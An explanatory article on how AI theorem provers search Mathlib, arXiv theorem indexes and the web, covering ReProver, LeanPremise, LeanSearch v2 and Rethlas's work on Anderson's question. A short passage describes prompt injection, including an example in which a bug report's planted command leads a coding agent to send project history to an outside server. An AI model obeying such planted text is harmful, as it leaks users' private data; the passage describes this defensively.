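# Literature search and web access in AI theorem provers

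## What a theorem prover is and why it looks things up

An AI theorem prover is a computer system that tries to prove a given mathematical statement. Most recent provers combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with tools that check the work and find facts. For several years, provers could search only one fixed library of mathematics, every line of which a machine had already checked. Many now search research papers, stored copies of web pages or the live internet. This gives them access to more mathematics, but also to text that nobody has checked, and it sometimes connects them to other people's computers.

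### Proof assistants, the kernel and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light are well-known examples, but most of the AI work now uses another one, Lean. Piotrowski, Fernández Mir and Ayers (2023), in *Machine-Learned Premise Selection for Lean*, give a small Lean theorem that serves well as a first example:

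```
theorem div_ne_zero (ha : a ≠ 0) (hb : b ≠ 0) : a / b ≠ 0 := by
  rw [div_eq_mul_inv]
  exact mul_ne_zero ha (inv_ne_zero hb)
```

Here *a* and *b* belong to any number system in which one can divide by everything except zero, such as the fractions. The part before `:=` is the statement that if *a* is not zero (assumption `ha`) and *b* is not zero (assumption `hb`), then *a*/*b* is not zero. The rest is the proof. Its first line uses the lemma `div_eq_mul_inv` to rewrite *a*/*b* as *a* times the inverse of *b*. The second line uses `inv_ne_zero` to conclude that the inverse of *b* is not zero, and then `mul_ne_zero` to conclude that the product is not zero, since both factors are nonzero.

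The commands `rw` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that build a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's logic that spells out the whole argument. The kernel, the small core program of a proof assistant, checks that term and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, Lean's kernel does nothing except check proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the faulty term fails the check. A small kernel also makes it practical to write a second, independent checker. Carneiro (2024) built one for Lean in *Lean4Lean*, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can recheck the entire standard library of Lean mathematics.

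That library is Mathlib, which volunteers maintain, and the three lemmas in the example come from it. Lean on its own contains very little mathematics. It defines the natural numbers, but, as *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) points out, the definition of a prime number and the theorem that 2 is prime are both in Mathlib. In July 2026 Mathlib held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to the official count cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (Yuan, 2026).

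Anyone who writes a Lean proof, human or machine, therefore has to find the right few lemmas among about 280,000 and give their exact names. Researchers call this task premise selection. In the 2023 data of Piotrowski and colleagues, written proofs that cited any premises cited an average of 2.35.

### Formal and natural-language provers

A formal prover is an AI system that writes proofs in a formal language, which a kernel then checks. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which worked in Lean on the non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after human experts had translated them. A natural-language prover writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people or other models have to judge whether the argument holds.

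Some projects combine prose proofs with formal ones. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Rethlas writes the proof in prose and a second system, Archon, translates it into Lean. Translating a statement or proof from prose into a formal language is called formalization, and it is difficult in itself.

Formal provers have an advantage because the kernel checks their proofs. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) insist that a language model's critique of a prose proof does not have the same standing as a proof assistant's check. But a prover that writes in prose can use more of what it retrieves, because it can cite a theorem from any published paper, while a formal proof can use only results that someone has already formalized. To use any other result, a formal prover has to formalize it and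 its proof first.

### Why research problems need retrieval

When a research proof needs some fact, the author typically cites a published theorem instead of proving it from scratch. *Re²Math* (2026) tests AI systems on 860 gaps in proofs from 631 papers, where each gap can be filled by a theorem from the literature.

A language model was trained on much of this literature and could in principle answer from memory, but it retains only part of what it saw. It reproduces famous theorems well, but it may omit a hypothesis from an obscure lemma in a 1987 paper or fail to recall the lemma at all. It also can't recall results that appeared after its training.

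Looking things up apparently doesn't help much on competition problems. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) ran five models on 488 olympiad-level problems in Lean, with and without material from Mathlib and from a map of mathematical relationships they had built. No form of lookup raised the share of problems solved by more than 3 percentage points, whereas extra training on Lean proofs raised it by 33 to 38.

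I would not carry that result over to research problems.

Contest problems draw on a fairly small stock of standard facts, which a well-trained model can store in its weights, and the Mathlib search in this experiment matched lemmas by name rather than by meaning. The averages also don't show that different kinds of lookup solved different problems. Choosing the best kind for each problem after the fact would have solved 6 to 58 percent more problems than the prover solved without help, though some of that gain may come from having four tries instead of one.

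Formal provers face the further problem that Mathlib covers only part of mathematics. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated how hard it would be to state in Lean the main result of each of the 207 papers the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. Stating a theorem takes much less work than proving it, but only 40 of the papers needed no definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Over ten months the team wrote out the statements for 50 papers by hand, starting with the easiest, and more could still be done. The breakdown by field is more informative: 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics, 20 of 50 in number theory, 2 of 29 in partial differential equations, and none of the 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. The team reports that theorems in some fields, including symplectic and Riemannian geometry, are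 often essentially impossible to state at present.

A failed search of the library can also mean several things. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) separates results that are absent from Mathlib, results that are present in a form the user cannot apply, and results that nobody has put together although Mathlib has all the ingredients. Its audit found no trace of Donsker's theorems, which are basic tools for studying how large samples behave.

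It is hard to say whether the gap will last. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that research mathematics grows faster than Mathlib does. But *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes more than 994,000 lines of Lean, built from the literature on finite simple groups in about seven months. By comparison, Mathlib had a reported 1.9 million lines in 2025. That pace is new, although lines of code are a rough measure and this code sits outside Mathlib.

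### Four levels of access

Provers differ in how far their searches reach. The table sets out the four levels, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Level of access | Who controls the text that comes in | What the search sends out | How fresh the material is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed library: a fixed, reviewed collection of formal results | The library's maintainers | Nothing, if the library is on the prover's own machine | As of the installed version |
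| Literature index: a prepared database of theorems or papers | The papers' authors write it; the index's builder selects it | A query to whoever hosts the index | As of the last rebuild |
| Cached web: a stored copy of web pages | Anyone who can publish a page; the cache's operator decides what to store | A query to the cache's operator, and no request to the sites | Varies from page to page |
| Live web: searches and page requests during the work | Anyone who can publish a page | Queries to search engines and requests to the sites | Current |

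A closed library has real quality control. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) reports that at least two maintainers must review each addition to Mathlib, and describes a surge of submissions from people working with language models. The kernel has checked every lemma in the library, though a lemma may still be useless for the problem at hand.

A literature index does not guarantee that the theorems in it are correct. Many indexes draw on arXiv, the free server where mathematicians post papers, usually before any referee has read them. Refereed papers can contain errors too. Browning and colleagues found that 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers they examined contained a theorem that was false as printed because it lacked an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial, and an expert would fill them in without noticing, but a prover that applies the printed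 statement literally could derive a false result.

Cached access gives a system far more material while still keeping it away from the sites themselves. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, uses cached access by default and gets its search results from an index that OpenAI maintains. The agents behind OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also read from what OpenAI calls a cached version of the internet. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page for a similar feature, warns that pages may be missing or out of date and that results may not show when a page was cached.

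Prompt injection is text in retrieved material that a model treats as an instruction, though its user never gave it. Cached pages can contain such text just as live pages can, so OpenAI describes the cache in its documentation as reducing exposure and tells users to keep treating web results as untrusted.

Live access can also let data leak out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the latest entry in the project's history to a stranger's server. Codex runs the command as part of the job. Operators can limit the damage by allowing only certain sites and certain kinds of request, but OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address such risks.

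The search level is only one of the settings that determine whether a prover can reach the internet. Many provers also run code, and an operator can let the search tool read the web while blocking network access for the code, or allow both. A prover limited to cached search may still reach the internet if its code has network access.

### What a kernel certifies

When a kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. A user can ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any gap that the author filled with the placeholder `sorry`. When the stakes are highest, a person writes the statement in a separate trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation,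 replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The manual lists unreviewed AI-generated proofs among those that call for protection against deliberate deception. Even after the strictest check, users have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code and the isolation of the build.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the original question. A translation that gets an edge case wrong can still be provable, but the proof then answers a different question. Experts often make such mistakes. After Browning and colleagues had written and reviewed their 50 statements by hand, an audit with AI models found errors they had made in 11, which they corrected before release. Formal Conjectures, a repository of research problems in Lean, held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had already incorporated 511 fixes for faulty translations.

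The kernel also does not check a proof's provenance, meaning whether its ideas came from the system's own reasoning, a source it retrieved, or its training data. By October 2 outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, but the rules did not standardize access to the source papers, and the kernel accepts a proof that follows the published argument just as it accepts an independent one. If a system finds a question's answer by searching during a test of reasoning, its score no longer measures reasoning. This problem is called search-time contamination. Outside tests, provenance determines who deserves credit. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has passed a formal check in Lean, while Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over credit, which such a check cannot settle.

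Finally, the kernel does not certify what else the system did while working, because the finished proof term it receives contains no record of the pages the system opened, the messages it sent or the programs it ran. Building a Lean proof also runs code, and the manual warns that tactics "can perform arbitrary actions when run". A malicious file can therefore compromise the computer that builds it before the kernel checks any of the proof, so comparator builds proofs in a sandbox.

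## Searching a closed library: ReProver and its successors

Before 2023, language models that wrote Lean proofs generally did not search anything. They took in the proof state (the open goals and available assumptions) and produced the next tactic from memory, including the exact name of any lemma it used. This works when the training proofs used that lemma on similar goals, but tends to fail when none of them used it.

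Yang, Swope and colleagues introduced ReProver in *LeanDojo* (2023). They believe it was the first language-model prover to retrieve premises from a formal library and give them to the model. ReProver is built on the LeanDojo toolkit, which extracts training data from Lean code and lets a program run tactics and read Lean's output. The toolkit now has a successor, *LeanDojo-v2* (2026). Newer provers far outperform ReProver, but much of the later work on library search builds on its approach.

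### How ReProver finds a lemma

The training data come from proofs that people wrote for Mathlib. For each tactic in a proof, LeanDojo records the proof state before and after, and the full name and location of every premise the tactic uses. The 2023 dataset covers 98,734 theorems and 217,776 tactics, about 129,000 of which use at least one premise.

A neural network called an encoder then turns each state and each premise into a vector, a long list of numbers. ReProver compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

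Training adjusts the encoder so that each state lands close to the premises its proof uses. The method is contrastive learning, which shows the encoder right and wrong answers side by side. A training batch contains *b* states. For every state, the batch includes one premise that the human author used in the next tactic and *n* premises that the author did not use, and training compares all *b* states with all *b*(*n* + 1) premises. It minimizes this loss, where *f* is the encoder:

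```
L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( lᵢⱼ − cos( f(sᵢ), f(pⱼ) ) )²
```

Here *i* runs over the states and *j* over the premises. The label *lᵢⱼ* is 1 if premise *pⱼ* is a right answer for state *sᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. The loss falls as right pairs approach a similarity of 1 and wrong pairs approach 0. Yang and colleagues first drew all the wrong answers at random, but the encoder then often picked wrong premises from the same file as the right one, so they took some of the wrong answers from that file.

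A Lean proof can use only premises that appear earlier in the same file or in files it imports. LeanDojo identifies these premises, which cuts the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160. ReProver computes the vectors for the library in advance, so each search only has to embed the current state and find the nearest premises. It attaches the text of the top 100 to the state, cuts the result to a fixed length and passes it to a second network, which suggests several next tactics. Lean runs them, and ReProver continues from the most promising state until no goals remain or time runs out.

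Yang and colleagues use the example of a theorem stating that the greatest common divisor of *n* and *n* is *n*. After the proof handles zero and unfolds the definition, the remaining goal is gcd((*n*+1) % (*n*+1), *n*+1) = *n*+1, where % gives the remainder after division. Suppose the encoder gives this state the vector (3, 4). The vectors here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Premise | Statement | Vector | Similarity to the goal | Label |
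|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mod_self` | *n* % *n* = 0 | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 |
| `gcd_zero_left` | gcd(0, *x*) = *x* | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0 |
| `sub_self` | *n* − *n* = 0 | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |

All four vectors have length 5, so the first similarity is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96. With `mod_self` at the top of the list, the second network generates `rewrite mod_self`, and the goal becomes gcd(0, *n*+1) = *n*+1. ReProver then searches again from this state. `gcd_zero_left` should now come first, and applying it finishes the proof. The theorem gcd(*n*, *n*) = *n* might have matched the original goal better than any of the three, but the filter removes it because a theorem cannot be used in its own proof.

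During training, the original state would add (1 − 0.96)² + (0 − 0.80)² + (0 − 0.60)² = 1.0016 to the loss. Almost all of this comes from the two premises with label 0, so training moves both away from the state. That makes sense for `sub_self`, which only looks like the right lemma, but less sense for `gcd_zero_left`, which the proof needs one step later.

### ReProver with and without retrieval

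Yang and colleagues gave ReProver one attempt of up to ten minutes at each test theorem and compared it with a version that wrote tactics without retrieval. When the theorems were split randomly between training and testing, ReProver proved 51.2 percent of the test theorems and the version without retrieval proved 47.6 percent. On a second split, where the test proofs used premises unseen in training, ReProver proved 26.3 percent and the version without retrieval proved 23.2 percent.

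The random split is easier because Mathlib has many runs of very similar lemmas about one concept. Yang and colleagues show two lemmas about quaternions, a kind of four-part number, that have identical proofs. If one of them is in the training data, a model can prove the other by repeating the proof it memorized. In the harder split, the human proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof used. The two quaternion lemmas share a premise, so if no training proof uses it, both lemmas have to be in the test set.

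Retrieval added 3 to 4 percentage points on both splits, although a much larger gain seemed likely on the second, where memory should fail. The retriever did worse on unfamiliar premises. Its top ten results contained 38 percent of the premises used in the human-written proofs on the random split and 28 percent on the harder one. The version without retrieval can also sometimes find a different proof that avoids the unfamiliar lemma, which would explain how it still proved almost a quarter of the theorems.

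### Better training examples

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) changed which premises count as the right ones for a retriever to return. The paper presents LeanHammer, a hammer, which is a tool that fills in small steps of a proof automatically. A search tool inside Lean first tries its own rules and then the premises that the retriever suggests. LeanHammer also translates goals into a simpler logic and sends them, with suggested premises, to an external theorem prover. If that prover succeeds, LeanHammer uses the premises from its proof to rebuild the proof in Lean, so the kernel can check it.

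LeanHammer's retriever, LeanPremise, also embeds states and premises and ranks the premises by cosine similarity. But a hammer has to finish a goal, not just take the next step, so LeanPremise's training counts every premise in the whole proof as correct, including those that Lean's automation used without the author naming them. In the example above, `gcd_zero_left` would have been labeled 1. A state has about 12 correct premises on average under this rule.

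Zhu and colleagues also dealt with a side effect of training in batches. Some lemmas appear in many proofs, so a premise included in the batch for one state is often a right answer for another. Their loss doesn't count such a premise as wrong for the second state. It also trains the encoder to score the right premise above the wrong ones, instead of pushing every similarity towards 1 or 0.

The largest version of LeanPremise found 72.7 percent of the right premises in its top 32 results. ReProver's retriever, which the LeanPremise team retrained on an updated Mathlib, found 38.7 percent, though it is more than twice the size. The comparison somewhat favours LeanPremise because it counts premises for the whole proof, while ReProver is trained to find premises only for the next tactic.

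REAL-Prover keeps ReProver's step-by-step approach but makes the wrong answers harder. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-Prover*, trained its retriever in two stages. The first resembles ReProver's training. In the second, they used the resulting encoder to rank the library for each training query, and picked a wrong premise at random from those ranked between 30th and 100th. These premises look relevant enough to mislead the encoder. The second stage minimizes

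```
L = max( d(x, p) − d(x, n) + m, 0 )
```

where *d* is the distance between two vectors, *x* is the state, *p* the right premise and *n* the wrong one. The loss reaches zero once the right premise is closer to the state than the wrong one by at least the margin *m*.

### Searching for a whole proof at once

Retrieval from the current state can miss the lemma that would make a proof short, because that lemma may have nothing obvious in common with the goal. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of proving that (*xᵖ* − 1)/(*x* − 1) cannot be factored over the integers when *p* is prime. The textbook proof substitutes a new variable and applies a standard test. A Lean proof needs only three lemmas, because the expression is a cyclotomic polynomial and Mathlib already has a theorem that every cyclotomic polynomial is irreducible. But the three lemmas are in distant parts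 of the library, and the problem never mentions cyclotomic polynomials.

LeanSearch v2 therefore plans the proof before it searches. Its standard mode is a search engine for Mathlib. Language models wrote an English description of every definition and theorem, starting with the most basic so that each description could build on earlier ones. A general-purpose encoder finds the 50 entries closest to a query, and a second model reorders them. The team did not train either model on Mathlib.

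The reasoning mode uses this search engine in a loop. A language model drafts an outline of the proof and writes a query for each step, and a second model discards unhelpful results, even if that leaves none. A judge decides whether the library can support the outline as a whole. If it cannot, the judge lists the steps that failed and why, and the system revises the outline, up to three times.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. They sorted the premises of each proof into groups of interchangeable lemmas, and the reasoning mode's top ten results included at least one lemma from 46.1 percent of the groups. The best general-purpose system for reasoning-heavy search reached 38.0 percent, and the best of three premise selectors that work from the proof state reached 9.3 percent. The other two selectors, ReProver and LeanPremise, reached 5.5 and 4.8 percent.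 Gao and colleagues point out that these selectors have a different task, finding premises for the current proof state. The reasoning mode covered every group a proof needed for only 30.4 percent of the theorems.

### How much retrieval adds to proving

Finding more of the right premises matters only if it leads to more proofs. The table shows how often the newer systems succeeded with and without retrieval.

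| System | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanHammer | Theorems held out from Mathlib | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| LeanHammer | Theorems from six projects outside Mathlib | 14.9% | 20.7% |
| REAL-Prover | FATE-M, 141 undergraduate algebra problems | 44.7% | 56.7% |
| REAL-Prover | ProofNet, 186 undergraduate textbook problems | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| LeanSearch v2 | FATE-H, 100 graduate-level algebra problems | 4% | 20% |
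| LeanSearch v2 | 50 theorems from recent additions to Mathlib | 4% | 14% |

The gain from retrieval depends heavily on the problems. With retrieval, REAL-Prover solved 17 more problems on FATE-M but only 2 more on ProofNet. Every problem in FATE-M relies on definitions and lemmas in Mathlib, which may explain part of the difference. Shen and colleagues give a similar reason for REAL-Prover's poor results on MiniF2F, whose olympiad problems make little use of Mathlib's theorems. Nabi and colleagues also found only small gains in their experiment on olympiad problems.

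Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect retriever would help LeanHammer. When they supplied exactly the premises from the human proof, LeanHammer proved 41.0 percent of the held-out theorems. The remaining failures come from other parts of the system, such as tools that do not handle induction.

The LeanSearch v2 experiment varied only the retriever. The prover was always a loop in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its proof up to eight times. On FATE-H, it solved 20 problems with LeanSearch v2, 16 with the next-best retriever, and 4 with no retrieval. The difference between the two retrievers could easily be chance, but the difference between 20 and 4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

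A stronger model that can revise its proofs and remember earlier attempts may depend less on retrieval. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a prover called AxProverBase one part at a time and tested it on 100 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They started with Claude Opus 4.5 writing a complete proof without help. Letting it revise the proof after seeing Lean's error messages helped most, followed by adding a memory of earlier attempts and then search tools.

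This ranking does not settle how useful library search is. The search tools included both a Mathlib search and a web search, and the team did not test them separately. The team also added them last, after feedback and memory had made some problems solvable. Finally, one would expect library search to help least on competition problems like the Putnam's.

The error messages are more direct evidence of what the tools may contribute. Errors from nonexistent lemma names fell by 53 percent between the version with feedback alone and the full system, though memory accounts for some of this. The benefit of search also depends on how well the model uses it. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude, 56 percent of failed attempts tried to import a file that Lean could not find. Gemini tended to use parts of older Lean and Mathlib versions, even though it had the same search tools and its prompt gave the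 current version.

The final version of AxProverBase, with more thinking time and up to 50 rounds, solved 66 percent of FATE-H. LeanSearch v2 solved at most 20 percent of the same problems with a weaker model and eight revisions, so the model and loop can matter more than the retriever. Gao and colleagues accept that a capable agent can make up for weak search by rephrasing its queries or proving the lemma itself. They argue for better retrieval partly because it improves the quality of the proofs. Mathlib's standards discourage duplicated code, and a prover that keeps re-proving existing lemmas produces longer proofs and wastes computation.

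### Why a bad result does little harm

Suppose ReProver had ranked `sub_self` first in the earlier example, and the second network had written `rewrite sub_self`. The goal contains no subtraction, so the tactic would fail. LeanDojo would return an error, and ReProver would try another candidate. REAL-Prover also discards tactics that Lean rejects, and the kernel still checks the finished proof.

A language model wrote the English descriptions in LeanSearch v2, so some may be wrong, and a wrong description can lead a prover to the wrong lemma. But the kernel checks the proof against the lemma's formal statement, not its description.

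Bad retrieval can waste a prover's time and leave it with fewer proofs. When Zhu and colleagues gave LeanHammer the premises that ReProver's retriever selected, it proved 12.0 percent of the theorems, compared with 16.9 percent with no premises. The drop seems to come from the stage that tries each premise directly as a proof step, where useless premises take up the available time. When LeanHammer sent the premises only to the external prover, they raised its success rate from 9.4 to 12.9 percent.

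A closed library also protects the prover from hostile text. ReProver's data come from one dated copy of Mathlib, and LeanSearch v2 indexes one numbered version. Nobody can change the text while the prover is working, and another team can repeat the search on the same material. Someone could in principle hide an instruction to a model in the comments that document Mathlib's lemmas, but the instruction would have to get past Mathlib's reviewers.

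LeanPremise also searches lemmas in the user's own project. This makes it more useful, but some of the text it searches has had no outside review.

### Hosted search and missing results

A reviewed library makes the incoming text safer, but a prover may still send private material out. By default, LeanPremise runs on a central server, and when a user calls it, Lean sends that server the current proof state and any lemmas and definitions the user has added. If the theorem is unpublished, this can reveal both the goal and the results leading up to it to whoever runs the server.

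Users can avoid this by running the search themselves. Zhu and colleagues have released the server's code, and a search takes about a second on a server without a graphics processor. LeanSearch v2 offers its standard mode through a public website. Its code is also open, but running it requires two models of 8 billion parameters each. Requena and colleagues ran their own copy of the original LeanSearch.

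A fixed copy of the library also goes out of date. Gao and colleagues sampled 200 entries from Mathlib to compare search engines, and 29 of those entries were missing from at least one engine's copy. A prover with an old index cannot find the newest lemmas and may retrieve names that have since changed.

The more serious limit is Mathlib's incomplete coverage. The success rates above barely measure its effect, because most of the tests draw on Mathlib itself or on problems that its lemmas can solve. LeanSearch v2 can work around some gaps by trying a different outline when its judge flags a step as unsupported, but this helps only if another route exists. Otherwise, the prover has to search the literature for a paper that proves the missing result.

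## Searching theorems on arXiv: Rethlas and Anderson's conjecture

Rethlas is a natural-language prover that searches arXiv for theorems. In 2026 it used a 2006 theorem to answer a question in algebra that had been open since 2014. Mathlib did not contain the 2006 theorem, so Rethlas's companion system, Archon, had to prove it in Lean as part of translating the proof. A team based largely at Peking University built both systems and describes them in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*.

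Rethlas consists of two agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside Codex. The generation agent writes a proof, and the verification agent accepts it or sends it back with comments. The generation agent can work through small examples, look for counterexamples, split the problem into subgoals or search the literature, in any order. For literature searches, it is instructed to start with Matlas, a search engine for mathematical statements, and then use web search for background and for references that turn up in the results.

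### How a theorem search engine works

Most search tools return whole papers. They work well when the title or abstract describes the result, but a prover often needs one lemma from the middle of a long paper on another subject. A theorem search engine lists each theorem as a separate entry. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TheoremSearch, built almost entirely from arXiv papers. Lemmas, which abstracts seldom mention, are the largest group of entries, at about 3.3 million.

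The first step in building such an engine is to extract the theorem statements. Mathematicians write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which commands mark where a theorem begins and ends. Many authors define their own commands, so Alexander and colleagues used three methods in turn. They first ran a parser that converts the source into a tree, which extracted 6.9 million theorems. Where the parser failed, they compiled the source with an added package that logged each theorem. They used pattern matching on the remaining papers.

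The current version of Matlas works from PDFs instead (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Matlas*). After text recognition, a language model writes search patterns to suit each document's layout. It then turns the matches into entries that record each statement's type, its content and the earlier statements it depends on.

The next step adds context, because a statement may make no sense outside its paper. One lemma in the Rethlas proof states that a certain ring has completion *T*, but only the previous lemma defines *T*. Ju and colleagues solve this by unfolding each statement. Statements that depend on nothing else in the document form layer 0, those that depend only on layer 0 form layer 1, and so on. A language model rewrites each layer using the finished layers below it, so the unfolded lemma would contain the definition of *T*. Alexander and colleagues instead have a language model describe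 each theorem in a short English "slogan" without symbols.

Finally, the engine ranks the entries by their cosine similarity to the query, as the Mathlib search engines do. With the smallest encoder that Alexander and colleagues tested, the right theorem appeared in the top 20 for 25 percent of queries when the engine used slogans, compared with 9 percent when it used the original LaTeX.

For this test, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems from memory.

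| Tool | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch, with reranking | 45.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 19.8% | – |
| Google, limited to arXiv | – | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | – | 2.7% |

The comparison favours TheoremSearch somewhat, because the team also used this test set to choose the encoder and prompts. Even so, TheoremSearch missed the right theorem more than half the time, so a failed search is weak evidence that a theorem does not exist.

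A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a match either. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to link statements in different papers to each other and to entries in formal libraries. A language model judge accepted only 48 percent of the pairs that scored above 0.8, and 87 percent of those above 0.9. Rethlas's instructions therefore tell it to look up the definitions in the source paper and check that a theorem applies before using it.

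Rethlas used an early version of Matlas, which held about 13.6 million statements from arXiv and did not use unfolding. The current version holds 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. Ju and colleagues made the change partly because they consider refereed papers more reliable than preprints. The change also extended coverage back to 1826, whereas arXiv began in 1991, but provers can't use the current version to find recent preprints.

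### The question

Anderson asked about Noetherian local rings. A ring is a system whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply. An ideal is a subset of a ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. For example, the even numbers are an ideal of the integers. A ring is Noetherian if each of its ideals is generated by finitely many elements, and local if it has a single largest ideal *m* other than the whole ring.

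The power series in *x*, such as 1 + *x* + *x*² + …, form a ring of this kind. Its largest ideal *m* contains the multiples of *x*, and *mᵏ* contains the series that start at *xᵏ* or later. Elements of *mᵏ* count as closer to zero as *k* grows.

A ring is quasi-complete if, for every sequence of ideals *A₁*, *A₂*, *A₃*, …, each contained in the one before, and every *k*, some *Aₛ* satisfies the first condition below. It is weakly quasi-complete if the second condition holds for every such sequence whose ideals have only 0 in common.

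```
quasi-complete:          Aₛ ⊆ (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ …) + mᵏ
weakly quasi-complete:   Aₛ ⊆ mᵏ
```

Every quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete. In 2014 D. D. Anderson asked whether the converse holds, a question the Rethlas team sometimes calls a conjecture.

### What the search found

Rethlas took about 45 minutes. Its first searches found the list of open problems that contains Anderson's question and a 2016 paper by Jonathan Farley on the same property. They also led to a simpler goal, because a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. A quotient is the ring that results from setting some ideal to zero. To show that the answer to Anderson's question is no, Rethlas needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

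It then gave Matlas a query phrased as the theorem it was looking for. The query described a weakly quasi-complete local ring with a particular quotient, a ring of fractions of polynomials in two variables, that lacks this property. Matlas returned a 2019 paper by Sarah Fleming and colleagues on how a ring relates to its completion, the larger ring obtained by adding all the missing limits, much as the real numbers complete the rational numbers. The paper's title doesn't mention quasi-completeness, so a title search for that term would have missed it.

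Rethlas drew up three plans. Two failed, but while working on them it kept searching this area and found a 2006 theorem by David Jensen. That theorem led to a fourth plan, which worked.

It is not entirely clear how Rethlas found Jensen's paper. The team credits Matlas, but the version Rethlas used covered only arXiv, and Rethlas's output lists the paper under its journal identifier, with no arXiv number. Perhaps Matlas returned an arXiv paper that cites or restates the theorem, and Rethlas followed the reference through web search.

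### How the proof uses Jensen's theorem

Jensen's theorem starts from a complete ring *T* and a prime ideal *P* of *T*, meaning an ideal that contains a product only if it contains one of the factors. The theorem gives exact conditions under which *T* is the completion of a ring *A* with two properties: *A* has unique factorization, as the integers do, and *P* contains every prime ideal of *T* whose only element in common with *A* is 0.

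Rethlas took *P* to be the zero ideal and *T* to be the ring of power series in *x*, *y* and *z* with complex coefficients, subject to the rule *x*² = *yz*. *T* does not have unique factorization, since *x* · *x* and *y* · *z* are different factorizations of the same element.

1. *T* meets Jensen's conditions, so a suitable ring *A* exists. Because *P* is zero, every nonzero prime ideal of *T* contains a nonzero element of *A*. By a theorem of Farley's, this makes *A* weakly quasi-complete.
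2. Let *Q* be the ideal that *x* and *y* generate in *T*. It is prime, no single element generates it, and no smaller nonzero prime ideal lies inside it. The elements of *A* that lie in *Q* form a prime ideal of *A*, and because *A* has unique factorization, they are the multiples of one prime element *a*.
3. The multiples of *a* in *T* all lie in *Q*. If they formed a prime ideal, it would have to equal *Q*, but no single element generates *Q*. So they do not form a prime ideal.
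4. Setting *a* to zero in *T* therefore gives a ring where two nonzero elements can multiply to zero. This ring is the completion of the quotient of *A* by *a*. By a theorem of Anderson's, that quotient is not weakly quasi-complete, so *A* is not quasi-complete.

Without Jensen's theorem, Rethlas would have had to construct *A* itself, which is by far the hardest part. The theorem guarantees only that *A* exists. The underlying construction relies heavily on the axiom of choice, so the proof does not describe the ring explicitly.

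The team attributes Rethlas's success largely to Matlas, but it did not report a run without Matlas. It also gave the question to the web version of GPT-5.4 Pro, another agent, which found a different valid counterexample. The ring in that counterexample comes from a 1962 book by Masayoshi Nagata, who had constructed the ring for another purpose, so a ring that answers Anderson's question had been in print for 52 years when he asked it. GPT-5.4 Pro also proved the criterion that Rethlas had cited from Farley.

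On a second problem, about algebraic groups, Rethlas, using the newer GPT-5.5, produced an essentially correct proof, while GPT-5.5 Pro's proof was wrong. Two problems are too few to separate the effect of theorem search from the systems' other differences.

### From one citation to 15,000 lines

Rethlas's proof cites each of its main outside results in a few sentences, but Archon had to prove in Lean every one that Mathlib lacked. Archon uses LeanSearch, the same group's Mathlib search engine, to find which results Mathlib already has, and web search to look for the papers the others come from.

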